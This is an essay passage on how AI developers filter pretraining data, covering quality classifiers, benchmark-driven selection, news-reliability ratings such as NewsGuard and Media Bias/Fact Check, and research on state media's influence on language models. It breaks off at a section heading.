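Newer filters use other standards, and the place to look for the value judgment differs from one to the next.

The value judgment in FineWeb-Edu is mainly in the grading prompt. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 give each page up to five points, then trained a small regression model to predict those grades. The first two points are for information that has some bearing on education. To stay in the dataset, a page needs a third point, which requires it to introduce "key concepts relevant to school curricula". An accurate report of a town council meeting or a perceptive concert review is unlikely to earn that point, so a local newspaper can lose nearly everything it has published, however good the work is.

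Penedo and colleagues compared a model trained on FineWeb with one trained on FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb kept by an educational filter. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. With the filter, perplexity fell from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia's mathematics pages but rose from 13.7 to 19.0 on its arts and entertainment pages and from 24 to 30 on Reddit posts. It also rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in English associated with African Americans, and from 99 to 192 on tweets in English associated with white Americans. The filter therefore worsened predictions of both kinds of informal English, especially the kind that the FineWeb model already predicted less well.

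DCLM's classifier gets its standard from positive examples rather than a grading prompt. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested several sets of these examples in *DataComp-LM*. For each set, they trained a classifier on about 200,000 positive examples and as many random web pages, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the 10% of pages that scored highest. The middle column shows the average score over 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. On MMLU, guessing scores about 25.

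| Positive examples | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers, largely machine-written, and ELI5 is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. This unlikely pair easily beat the mixture that imitates GPT-3's reference corpus. RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, scored 36.9 in a comparable run, so selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia may have been slightly worse than not selecting at all. (Li and colleagues could not fully explore how much scores vary between runs, so gaps of a point or so mean little.)

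The classifier's examples and threshold were both chosen by benchmark score. Keeping 15% of pages instead of 10% lowered the average score to 39.8, and keeping 20% lowered it to 38.7. Unlike GPT-3's rule, this one has no random draw, so a site whose pages all score just below the threshold loses all of them.

Some developers combine several signals, and their judgment then lies partly in how they combine them. In *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) sorted French pages by a classifier's label (low, medium or high) and by a perplexity band (head, middle or tail). They kept high-labelled pages from the head and middle bands and medium-labelled pages from the head band only, so even a high-labelled page was dropped if it fell in the tail. A more generous rule could keep any page that does well on either signal.

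Developers often start from an English standard when they filter text in other languages. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* describes a 2025 German test of two such standards. A classifier trained on examples like DCLM's improved the model, while one trained on examples like FineWeb-Edu's left it no better than unfiltered text did.

The threshold can also cause trouble when a language model grades the pages. According to *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 ranked documents in roughly the same order as human annotators but often gave them different grades on a scale from 0 to 5. A developer who keeps everything Gemma grades 3 or higher could therefore keep far too much or far too little. Keeping the top tenth of its ranking would mostly avoid this problem.

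A strict threshold is also a bigger problem in a language with less text. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) trained each test model on 103 billion tokens. When it kept only 10% of the Arabic pages, it had to repeat the remaining text ten times to reach that amount.

Another method, from *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (Thrush et al., 2024), ranks whole websites by how strongly existing language models' success at predicting a site's text correlates with their scores on a benchmark. Suppose models A, B, C and D finish in that order on a science test. If they finish in the same order at predicting text from a chemistry site, the rank correlation is 1, and the site goes to the top of the list. If their order on a poetry site is B, D, A, C, the correlation is 0, and the site ranks far below.

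The algorithm then takes all the text from the highest-ranked domain, then the next, and so on until it has enough tokens, leaving out the remaining domains. The result is effectively an allowlist that no person compiled. Its value judgments come from the benchmark, since a test of literary interpretation might well have put the poetry site first. But unlike a page classifier, the algorithm produces a list of sites that a developer can publish.

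### The case from benchmark results

Developers can make a strong case for these filters because models trained on the filtered data score higher on benchmarks. FineWeb-Edu raised scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. DCLM's filter did better still in Li and colleagues' tests, where a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM's data and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu's.

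Filtering also greatly reduces the computation needed to reach a given accuracy. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 models to compare filters at different scales. Models trained on text selected by their filter matched the accuracy of models trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth of the computation. A developer who gave up filtering to be fair to more websites would need much more computation for the same scores.

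But the gains are uneven. When Mizrahi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, DCLM's filter raised the average over ten benchmarks from 63.3 to 64.8. More than half of that gain came from MMLU, which rose by 8.5 points, and four of the ten scores fell slightly. The best share of text to keep also rose with the amount of training computation, from the top 3% at 10^20 arithmetic operations to about 30% at 10^23. Large models now train with more computation than that, so if the trend continues, always keeping only the top 10% removes many sites that such models could use.

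In a study by Li and colleagues, the filter that agreed best with human readers did not select the best training data. Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI labeled about 500 web pages as good or bad for training. A filter that asks a language model whether a page is helpful agreed with them best, at about 0.82 (0.5 is chance). Training on the pages it selected gave an average task score of only about 28.5, while data chosen by several simpler classifiers scored above 31. The simple classifiers with the best and worst task scores agreed with the labels equally well, at about 0.73. Li and colleagues suspect that human curators would choose too narrow a range of text. However, the instructions encouraged the annotators to look at the benchmark tasks first, so they were not judging quality in general.

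### Quality or likeness to the test

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested the usual explanation for why quality filters help, which is that the classifier finds web pages similar to its reference set. They trained models of 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of pages. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as the selection became stricter. If the usual explanation were right, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference text. With most reference sets they improved at first and then got worse, and with two of them, models trained on the strictest selections did worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

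The reason lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal one gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding such a page in the reference set and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it on the ordinary web. Suppose that page A has a probability of 0.010 in both. It scores 0.5. Page B has only 0.002 in the reference set but 0.0001 on the web, and it scores 0.95, although page A is five times as typical of the reference set. A website can therefore lose its pages for resembling the rest of the web, even if the reference corpus is full of writing like it.

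Nait Saada and colleagues also proposed a test for real quality. A model trained on cleaner text should predict even the dirtier text better than a model trained on the dirtier text does. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling its words, but not when they ranked pages with a classifier. They conclude that these filters are only a way "to better align with downstream evaluations", meaning benchmarks. They still recommend classifiers for removing bad data at scale, so the finding is a reason to doubt that the filters measure quality, but not a reason to stop using them. Most of their experiments used small models and one benchmark.

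Other results suggest that much of the gain comes from keeping certain kinds of page. *Organize the Web* (Wettig et al., 2025) sorted pages by topic and by format, such as tutorial or news article, and adjusted how much of each kind a model trained on. This alone raised the average over nine benchmarks from 51.6 to 54.6, slightly above FineWeb-Edu's 54.2. Combining the two gave 56.2, so FineWeb-Edu's grades add something beyond the mix of topics and formats. *AboutMe* (2024) also found that some quality classifiers act as topic filters, and that regression-based ones give most Common Crawl pages low scores.

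Mizrahi and colleagues explicitly aimed to select web pages that resemble benchmark questions. Their method ranks a sample of pages by similarity to each of thousands of questions, gives each page its best rank for any question, and trains a classifier to recognise the top tenth. When they targeted the ten benchmarks they would test the model on, its average score rose to 66.5, compared with 64.8 for DCLM's filter. On 39 other benchmarks, the same model came third with 44.2, behind DCLM's 46.3. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

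Aiming at benchmarks isn't necessarily bad. Mizrahi and colleagues also targeted the 39 benchmarks and tested the model on the original ten, none of which were among the targets. The model scored 65.0, about the same as with DCLM's filter. A varied set of tests seems a reasonable stand-in for general ability, but it leaves out anything nobody has written a test for, and a site about local history or amateur poetry gains little from it.

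Godey and colleagues tried to select for good writing rather than benchmark performance. They trained their classifier on text graded for accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A language model used as a judge tended to prefer their finished models' writing in both French and English, but their models scored lower than comparable ones on benchmarks. They attribute much of the gap to the choice of data, though their own controlled comparison makes that less certain. When they trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each, the model trained on their classifier's top 10% did about as well as the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. Other training decisions may therefore account for some of the gap.

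A filter that favours question-and-answer pages could also raise benchmark scores partly by adding test questions to the training data. Benchmark questions leak onto the web, and Godey and colleagues found that some quality classifiers rate the leaked copies very highly. One educational website in DCLM's dataset had published a large part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers. They found exact matches for 24% of MMLU questions in the training data for OLMo 2, an open model that used DCLM's dataset, and for 1% in the data for its predecessor.

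Leakage probably does not explain most of the gain. Li and colleagues removed the MMLU questions and answers they could detect in DCLM's data and trained again, and the score rose from 51.8 to 52.7. Mizrahi and colleagues took a similar step, and their average changed by 0.2 points. Neither check would catch a reworded question.

Mizrahi and colleagues compared DCLM's filter with the filter that targeted the 39 benchmarks. The two produced almost equally good models, both on those benchmarks and on the other ten, yet only 32% of the pages in their top tenths were the same. A developer can use benchmark scores to show that either filter is better than none, but not to justify choosing one set of pages over the other. A site that loses most of its pages under one filter might keep them under the other without lowering the model's scores.

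## Using news-reliability ratings to exclude outlets

A developer who wants to keep unreliable news out of a corpus cannot rely on a quality classifier. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable outlets. The developer can instead use reliability ratings, which are scores that an organisation gives to whole news outlets for their journalistic practice or factual record, and remove every domain that scores below a chosen number. The company NewsGuard and the website Media Bias/Fact Check each rate thousands of outlets, but they measure different things.

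### How NewsGuard scores an outlet

NewsGuard's analysts, who are trained journalists, judge a site on nine criteria and award either all of a criterion's points or none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists how many points each criterion is worth.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
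| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard describes sites with 60 points or more as credible, some of them "with exceptions". It tells readers to proceed with caution on sites that score 40 to 59, and with "maximum caution" on those below 40. It gives no score to satire sites or to platforms where users publish with little vetting, so a developer needs a separate rule for them.

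If a NewsGuard analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, the company asks the site for comment before publication and prints any reply in a written explanation called a Nutrition Label. At least one senior editor and the co-chief executives review every label. An outlet that still disagrees can send a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes, or change its practices and wait for the next review. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved after dealing with its analysts.

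All-or-nothing scoring can rank a misleading site above an accurate one. A site that fails the first criterion can fail the second for the same reason. If it passes the other seven, it scores 60 and NewsGuard rates it credible with exceptions. (In practice, a site that leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected would probably also lose the 12.5 points for corrections and score 47.5.) A hypothetical village news site might report accurately but have published no corrections this year, mix news with opinion, and not name its owner, editor or writers. It would lose 42.5 points and score 57.5. A developer who excludes sites scoring below 60 would remove the village site and could keep the misleading one.

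The transparency criteria make sense for readers, who may want to know who is behind a story before trusting it. They matter less for deciding whether text is worth training a model on. NewsGuard itself admits that the criteria penalize professional outlets in dangerous places, which often withhold their writers' names and score 95 instead of 100 as a result.

### How Media Bias/Fact Check scores an outlet

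Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* describes ratings for factual reporting, political bias and credibility. Reviewers read at least 10 headlines and five full stories from each outlet. Contractors and volunteers may contribute research, but the primary editor makes the final decision. The published method does not include asking outlets for comment before publication, but the organisation promises to correct factual errors when it receives credible evidence.

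The factual score is a weighted average,

F = 0.40c + 0.25s + 0.25t + 0.10o

where c stands for failed fact checks, s for sourcing, t for transparency and o for one-sidedness. Each runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). A total from 2.0 to 4.4 earns the label "Mostly Factual", and 4.5 to 6.4 earns "Mixed". For c, reviewers count uncorrected failures from the past five years, and ten or more give the maximum of 10. An outlet with ten failures and a perfect record on everything else would therefore score 4.0 and still be "Mostly Factual".

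Because c is a count and not a rate, ten failures in 100,000 articles hurt an outlet's rating as much as ten in 200. Small outlets also have an advantage because fact-checkers may never look at them. The reviewers do their own searches for misinformation too, which should catch some of what the fact-checkers miss.

The credibility rating includes factors that have little to do with accuracy. An outlet gets up to four points for factual reporting, up to three for lack of political bias, up to two for traffic, and one for existing for ten years. It loses one or two points if its country restricts press freedom. A total of six or more counts as high credibility, and two or less counts as low.

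Suppose three outlets all have a "High" factual record (3 points) and a clear left or right bias (1 point). The first is large and long established, so it gets 7 points and a high credibility rating. The second is small and new, so it gets 4 points and a medium rating. The third is also small and new, but it publishes in a country that the organisation classes under "total oppression", so it gets 2 points and a low rating. The third outlet could easily be a dissident newspaper. A developer who filters by the credibility rating would remove it, while one who filters by the factual rating would keep it.

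The bias scale is also centred on the United States, as Media Bias/Fact Check warns. Support for social democracy, an ordinary position in much of Europe, counts as −5 on an economic scale that runs from −10 to +10.

### What agreement between raters can prove

If several rating organisations independently reach similar results, a developer has some protection against the quirks of any one of them. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found them highly similar, according to *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly, 2025).

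Lin and colleagues then merged the six sets of ratings into one score. Because no organisation rates every site, they first filled the gaps with estimates (imputation). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between sites. When raters mostly agree on which sites are best and worst, one combination captures much of that variation. The resulting score, called PC1, runs from 0 for the lowest quality to 1 for the highest.

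A merged score of this kind measures what the raters have in common, which may include their mistakes. Write the score that rater i gives an outlet as

r_i = q + b + e_i

where q is the outlet's real reliability, b is an error that all the raters share, and e_i is rater i's own error. Averaging over many raters shrinks the individual errors, provided they are independent, but it leaves b untouched. If all six raters take 0.2 off an outlet because they dislike its politics, the average will be 0.2 too low as well. A principal component has the same limitation. Imputation adds a smaller problem, because an estimate based on other ratings is not another opinion, so a site that only one organisation has reviewed may seem to have more support for its score than it does.

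The raters are also not fully independent of each other. Media Bias/Fact Check relies mainly on fact-checkers affiliated with one international network, and other raters may well read the same fact checks. PIEGraph's *Methods and Data* reports that NewsGuard gives Media Bias/Fact Check 100 out of 100. This shows that one rater approves of the other's practices, but not that either has rated a particular newspaper correctly. Testing that would require people to check a random sample of claims from each outlet without knowing where the claims came from.

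A language model could rate outlets cheaply, but it would be a poor independent check on the published ratings. Its training data may have included those ratings, which it might repeat, and the rest of the data may have given it a political lean. An auditor could test for this lean by comparing the model's scores for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with equally good factual records, then repeating the test on articles with the outlets' names removed. Media Bias/Fact Check does not let AI tools assign its ratings. NewsGuard described its analysts in 2025 as "powered by multiple AI tools", without specifying what the tools do.

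### Giving every article its outlet's score

Ratings apply to outlets rather than individual pages, so McElroy and colleagues gave each article the score of the site that published it. They started with 10.9 million articles from Common Crawl's news archive for 2018 to 2024, of which 7.5 million were in English. About 1.4 million came from one of 579 domains with a PC1 score. They split these at the median score, 0.8301, into a "low" and a "high" class of about 706,000 articles each, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart.

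The best classifier, the language model ModernBERT-large, was right 87.4% of the time using the first 256 tokens of an article. A simpler method based on 194 measures of grammar and style was right 73.6% of the time. McElroy and colleagues suggest that such tools could help researchers filter collections of news.

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the researchers split their data at random by article. Nearly every large outlet must have had articles in both the training and the test portions, so the classifier could have done well partly by recognising an outlet's house style, usual place names or a recurring phrase. To test whether it can judge an unfamiliar newspaper, the researchers would need to keep whole outlets out of training.

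The median is also an odd cutoff for a filter. It suits an experiment that needs two equal classes, but it puts an outlet with a PC1 score of 0.82 in the same "low" class as one with 0.05. A developer who filtered at the median would discard half of the articles, however accurate they were.

The larger problem is that each article gets its outlet's rating, regardless of its own accuracy. Suppose outlet A has a high rating and 100,000 articles, 3% of them misleading, and outlet B has a low rating and 5,000 articles, 30% of them misleading. B's share of misleading articles is ten times A's, but a filter that removes B deletes 3,500 sound articles along with 1,500 misleading ones and leaves A's 3,000 misleading articles in the corpus. If both outlets carry the same news agency report, one copy is labeled "high" and the other "low".

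McElroy and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not be perfect and stress that their classifiers do not check facts. They defend the labels as a reasonable trade-off because people cannot rate more than a million articles by hand. That trade-off is fair for a study of writing style but harder to accept for a training filter, because a wrong label deletes the article. Media Bias/Fact Check asks researchers to apply its data only to whole sources, and recommends checking even its "questionable" sources article by article.

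Ratings also go out of date, as blocklist entries do. NewsGuard looks mainly at what a site has published in recent months and at older falsehoods the site still features, so a current score may be a poor guide to the reliability of an article from 2018.

### What the cut-off decides

In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models*, Sibarium (2026) reported several outlets' NewsGuard scores. The article appeared in the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site that NewsGuard also rates. The scores show how much the list of excluded outlets depends on the cutoff score a developer chooses. The third column of the table leaves out the 22 points for not publishing false content at a significant level.

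| Outlet | Score | Points from the other eight criteria | Cut at 60 | Cut at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Free Beacon | 80 | 58 | kept | kept |
| Daily Wire | 49.5 | 27.5 | removed | kept |
| China Daily (Chinese state newspaper) | 44.5 | 22.5 | removed | kept |
| China Global Television Network | 44.5 | 22.5 | removed | kept |
| One America News Network | 22.5 | 22.5 | removed | removed |
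| Newsmax | 20 | 20 | removed | removed |
| The Federalist | 17.5 | 17.5 | removed | removed |

(Sibarium does not give the Daily Wire's or the Chinese broadcaster's result on the 22-point criterion, but both must have passed it, because the other weights cannot add up to 49.5 or 44.5.)

A cutoff of 60 excludes both China Daily and Newsmax from the training data, while a cutoff of 40 excludes Newsmax but keeps China Daily. NewsGuard's labels offer some support for either number, since they advise readers to "proceed with caution" below 60 and with "maximum caution" below 40. A cutoff of 45 would exclude both Chinese outlets and keep the Daily Wire. No cutoff can exclude China Daily and keep Newsmax, because Newsmax has the lower score. A developer who wants that result needs a second rule, such as one based on state ownership.

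One America News Network and China Daily earned the same number of points on the other eight criteria, and Newsmax earned 2.5 fewer. One pass-or-fail judgment about how much false content each site publishes accounts for the whole gap between China Daily and One America News, and nearly all of the gap between China Daily and Newsmax. If Newsmax had passed, it would have scored at least 42, and a cutoff of 40 would not have excluded it.

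NewsGuard used to show readers a red or green mark, with the cutoff at a score of 60. It now displays the score itself because the score is more precise, according to its *Note to Users*. A filter that excludes outlets below a cutoff discards that precision. Developers could keep some of it by using the score as a weight, so that low-scoring outlets appear in training less often but are not excluded.

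### Are the scores politically fair?

Critics argue that NewsGuard favours the left. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), published by the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters, reported that left-leaning outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Sibarium writes that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers gave money to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, while six gave to Republicans.

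NewsGuard replies that its criteria, such as whether an outlet publishes corrections, are public and apolitical. Its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told Sibarium that Fox News, the New York Post and many other conservative outlets score much higher than China Daily. Fox News also scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning MSNBC.

Neither side's numbers settle whether NewsGuard is biased against conservatives. A 25-point gap could come from biased raters, a real difference in accuracy, or the choice of outlets to compare. The donations show the political sympathies of some people at the company, but not how its analysts applied the criteria. Fox's higher score than MSNBC's disproves the claim that NewsGuard always marks conservative outlets down, but it could still be biased against them on average.

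NewsGuard's published criteria only partly support its reply. They are detailed and do not penalise opinion as such, but they often leave the decision to "NewsGuard's judgment", and some decisions require a sense of where the political centre lies. The Free Beacon lost 12.5 points because NewsGuard found that it advances a conservative perspective without disclosing it. An outlet can avoid this penalty by stating its viewpoint, so the rule applies equally to left and right. But analysts still have to decide which outlets have a viewpoint to disclose, and they might be slower to notice one that seems like common sense to them.

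NewsGuard also makes mistakes. Its label for the Free Beacon cited an article about voter registration through medical software as an example of false or misleading content. Sibarium presented web pages that supported the article, and NewsGuard removed the passage, although Skibinski did not concede an error. The example had not affected the outlet's score. An outlet can therefore get a label corrected, at least when one of its reporters pursues the matter. As with a blocklist, however, the correction may not reach copies that developers already hold.

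The critics' second objection, that NewsGuard rates state media and partisan media on one scale, is stronger. NewsGuard acknowledges that China Daily has denied considerable evidence of human rights abuses against the Uyghurs. Skibinski said the paper still passed the 22-point criterion because its false claims were not frequent enough. He conceded that, because China controls information, the paper may publish falsehoods that nobody can disprove with the available evidence, but he thinks relying on that evidence is better than guessing.

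Judging outlets by the claims that outsiders can disprove favours those from countries that suppress evidence. Suppose 10% of a state newspaper's claims are false, but outsiders can disprove only one in five of those. An analyst could then find falsehoods in at most 2% of its claims. If 4% of a partisan website's claims are false and outsiders can disprove nine in ten of those, the analyst could find up to 3.6%. The website would look worse, although the newspaper's rate of false claims is two and a half times as high. Nobody knows the real figures for China Daily or Newsmax, but a more careful analyst would not remove this bias.

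Under a rule now in NewsGuard's criteria, government-owned outlets can fail for quoting their owner's false claims accurately but uncritically, though only "in some cases". Gene Hamilton, president of the conservative legal group America First Legal, told Sibarium that it would be better not to rate Chinese outlets at all. That would avoid the false comparison, but a developer would still have to decide what to do with them.

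### What AI developers have done with the ratings

NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI developers for years. In a press release, NewsGuard (2023) announced a machine-readable package of outlet ratings and known false claims, and said that developers could use such tools "during supervised learning to train transformer models". Its product page, *Detox Your AI*, offers the ratings for "model training and RAG processes". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a system looks up documents and uses them to write its answer.)

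There is much less evidence that anyone accepted the offer. In *How AI Companies Can Use NewsGuard Trust Data*, published on NewsGuard's website, McCoole (2023) wrote that Microsoft's Copilot chatbot was the first to gain access to the data. McCoole does not specify whether this meant checking sources when Copilot searches the web, displaying scores beside links, or finetuning. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, relayed a report that Microsoft had bought NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims "to train Bing Chat", Copilot's earlier name. That catalogue describes individual claims and is a separate product from the outlet ratings. The Daily Wire's *Microsoft Told Ted Cruz It Had Nothing To Do With NewsGuard* reports that Microsoft publicly distanced itself from NewsGuard in February 2025.

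In June 2026, Anthropic and Microsoft both told Sibarium that they do not use NewsGuard data to train their models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond. Skibinski said that AI companies do not license the data on domestic news sites, although they would be welcome to, and that the industry's only use of NewsGuard's data had been through a product called FAILSafe. NewsGuard (2025) launched FAILSafe to supply false narratives and lists of websites from Russian, Chinese and Iranian influence operations. (The Free Beacon changed its headline, which first had NewsGuard helping to "train" AI models, to "program".)

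Skibinski's account is hard to reconcile with some of NewsGuard's earlier statements. FAILSafe began in March 2025, but Copilot supposedly had access to NewsGuard's data by December 2023. The FAILSafe press release itself describes the company's data on 35,000 sources as "deployed to fine-tune and provide guardrails for generative AI models". NewsGuard may have exaggerated in its marketing, or Skibinski may have been describing only current customers. Either way, none of these statements shows that a developer used NewsGuard's scores to remove outlets from pretraining data, and the two developers that answered denied any use in training.

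NewsGuard has documented uses of its data that take effect after training. Co-chief executive Steven Brill says the company's chatbot, NewsGuard AI, draws only on sources that NewsGuard considers reliable, so it works as an allowlist for search. *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian 'Infection'* (2025) describes a test in which NewsGuard used its data to filter chatbot answers. The company excluded publishers linked to hostile foreign governments as well as those that repeatedly publish false claims, so it did not rely on a single score to deal with state media.

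Scores can also appear beside a chatbot's answers without the developer's involvement. NewsGuard (2026) announced that its ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses", but they come from a browser extension that users install.

### The US government's dispute with NewsGuard

NewsGuard's ratings have also led to a federal lawsuit. The dispute concerns brands' use of the ratings to avoid advertising on certain sites. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, soon to become chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, the FTC demanded records on NewsGuard's methods, communications and every outlet it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, then sued in February 2026, arguing that the demand was retaliation for protected speech. The U.S. Press Freedom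 Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* gives this chronology.

The FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that NewsGuard said effectively barred Omnicom from using its services. On April 15, 2026, the FTC (2026) and a coalition of states announced an action against what they described as collusion between the largest advertising agencies. The resulting settlement bars Dentsu, WPP and Publicis from directing clients' ad spending based on views about news accuracy or journalistic standards, unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to.

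The FTC dropped its demand for records the next day because the settlement had made it unnecessary. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* celebrated the withdrawal, but NewsGuard told the court that the settlement had made the harm worse by keeping more agencies from buying NewsGuard's ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026) reports that its lawyer argued the case before federal appeals judges on October 6, 2026. The judges asked him what kind of harm the FTC's actions had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

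These orders bind advertising companies and do not prevent AI developers from filtering news by reliability, but they may discourage developers from disclosing that they do. A company that has seen a regulator pursue NewsGuard and its customers has a reason to avoid outside ratings, or to build its own list of outlets and keep it private. A private list would be harder to check than NewsGuard's scores, which come with published criteria, a written explanation and a way for the outlet to reply.

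## Deciding whether to exclude state media and propaganda sites

NewsGuard ranks China Daily above Newsmax, so a developer who wants to keep government propaganda out of a corpus needs a separate rule for state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, funds or controls. These range from the BBC to the Russian broadcaster RT. The State Media Monitor database sorts them into seven levels of control. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) merged these levels into two categories, "controlled" and "independent", and counted the pages from each in the FineWeb corpora.

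Some propaganda sites have no newsroom. The Pravda network, for example, publishes pro-Kremlin claims in bulk on more than 200 websites, largely with AI tools.

### Why keeping these sites is also a choice

Every developer leaves some pages out of the training data, and *Olmo 3* kept about one in eighty. A developer might still prefer to keep all state media and propaganda sites so that the model can learn from everything, but neutrality is a weak reason to keep RT when the same pipeline drops a local history society's site for its punctuation.

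The web is also an unbalanced sample of opinion. Governments publish a great deal and seldom charge for it, while many independent outlets have put up paywalls or blocked AI crawlers. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in FineWeb's English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages, so controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all pages, while independent public broadcasters shrank from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the last and sharpest part of this shift, from late 2024, to crawler opt-outs. A developer who respects opt-outs and makes no other decision about state media will therefore include the controlled outlets but very little from independent broadcasters such as the BBC.

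The imbalance can be much larger on particular subjects. The same dataset has 215,984 English-language articles from Russian controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it.

Finally, people reading RT know their source, but a chatbot's answer to a question about Crimea doesn't show which outlets influenced it. These are good reasons to treat leaving such sites in the training data as a decision. Whether excluding them is the better decision depends on how much their text affects a model and whether a domain blocklist can remove it.

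### How state-scripted text affects models

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six connected studies. Five concern China, where the researchers could trace particular articles to the state. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had linked to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users approved political content.

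Study 1 looked for text from state articles in CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl. The researchers counted a page as a match when its five-word sequences overlapped heavily with those in a state article. They found more than 3.1 million matches, or 1.64% of the corpus's Chinese pages. Among pages that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. The same method matched only 0.13% of pages to Chinese Wikipedia.

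Study 2 tested whether commercial models had been trained on text from state articles. The researchers gave OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of these articles, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They did so at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but it doesn't show which websites they came from.

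Study 3 gives the most direct evidence about cause. The researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or random CulturaX pages without state text. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other state news had a weaker effect, and the random pages had the weakest. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

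Study 4 compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each was originally in. On questions about China, nine research assistants chose GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, close to chance. With a language model as judge, the figure for questions about China was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

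**Study 5** repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same tendency.

Study 6 extended the analysis to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models favoured its rulers when asked in its own language rather than in English. The models in the original studies are now old, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports that the pattern held when the same researchers repeated this audit with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

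Only Study 3 shows that state text causes more favourable answers, and it shows this for one small model and, in a replication, for Llama 3.1. Studies 4 and 5 are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question. They show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, which could be due to state media, different views among people who write in Chinese, or developers finetuning their models mostly in English. Study 6 is correlational. The researchers checked that the models did not simply favour every country when asked in the languages of countries with little press freedom, but those countries differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues admit that no single study is decisive and argue that state control of the media is the explanation that best fits all six.

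That seems a fair conclusion about influence, but it doesn't show what a blocklist would achieve. In Study 3, every page of the added text was scripted, and the model was trained on it last, when training tends to have the strongest effect. In CulturaX, state text makes up 1.64% of the Chinese pages and is mixed in with everything else. Nobody in these studies trained a model from scratch with the state text removed.

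### How propaganda gets into the crawl

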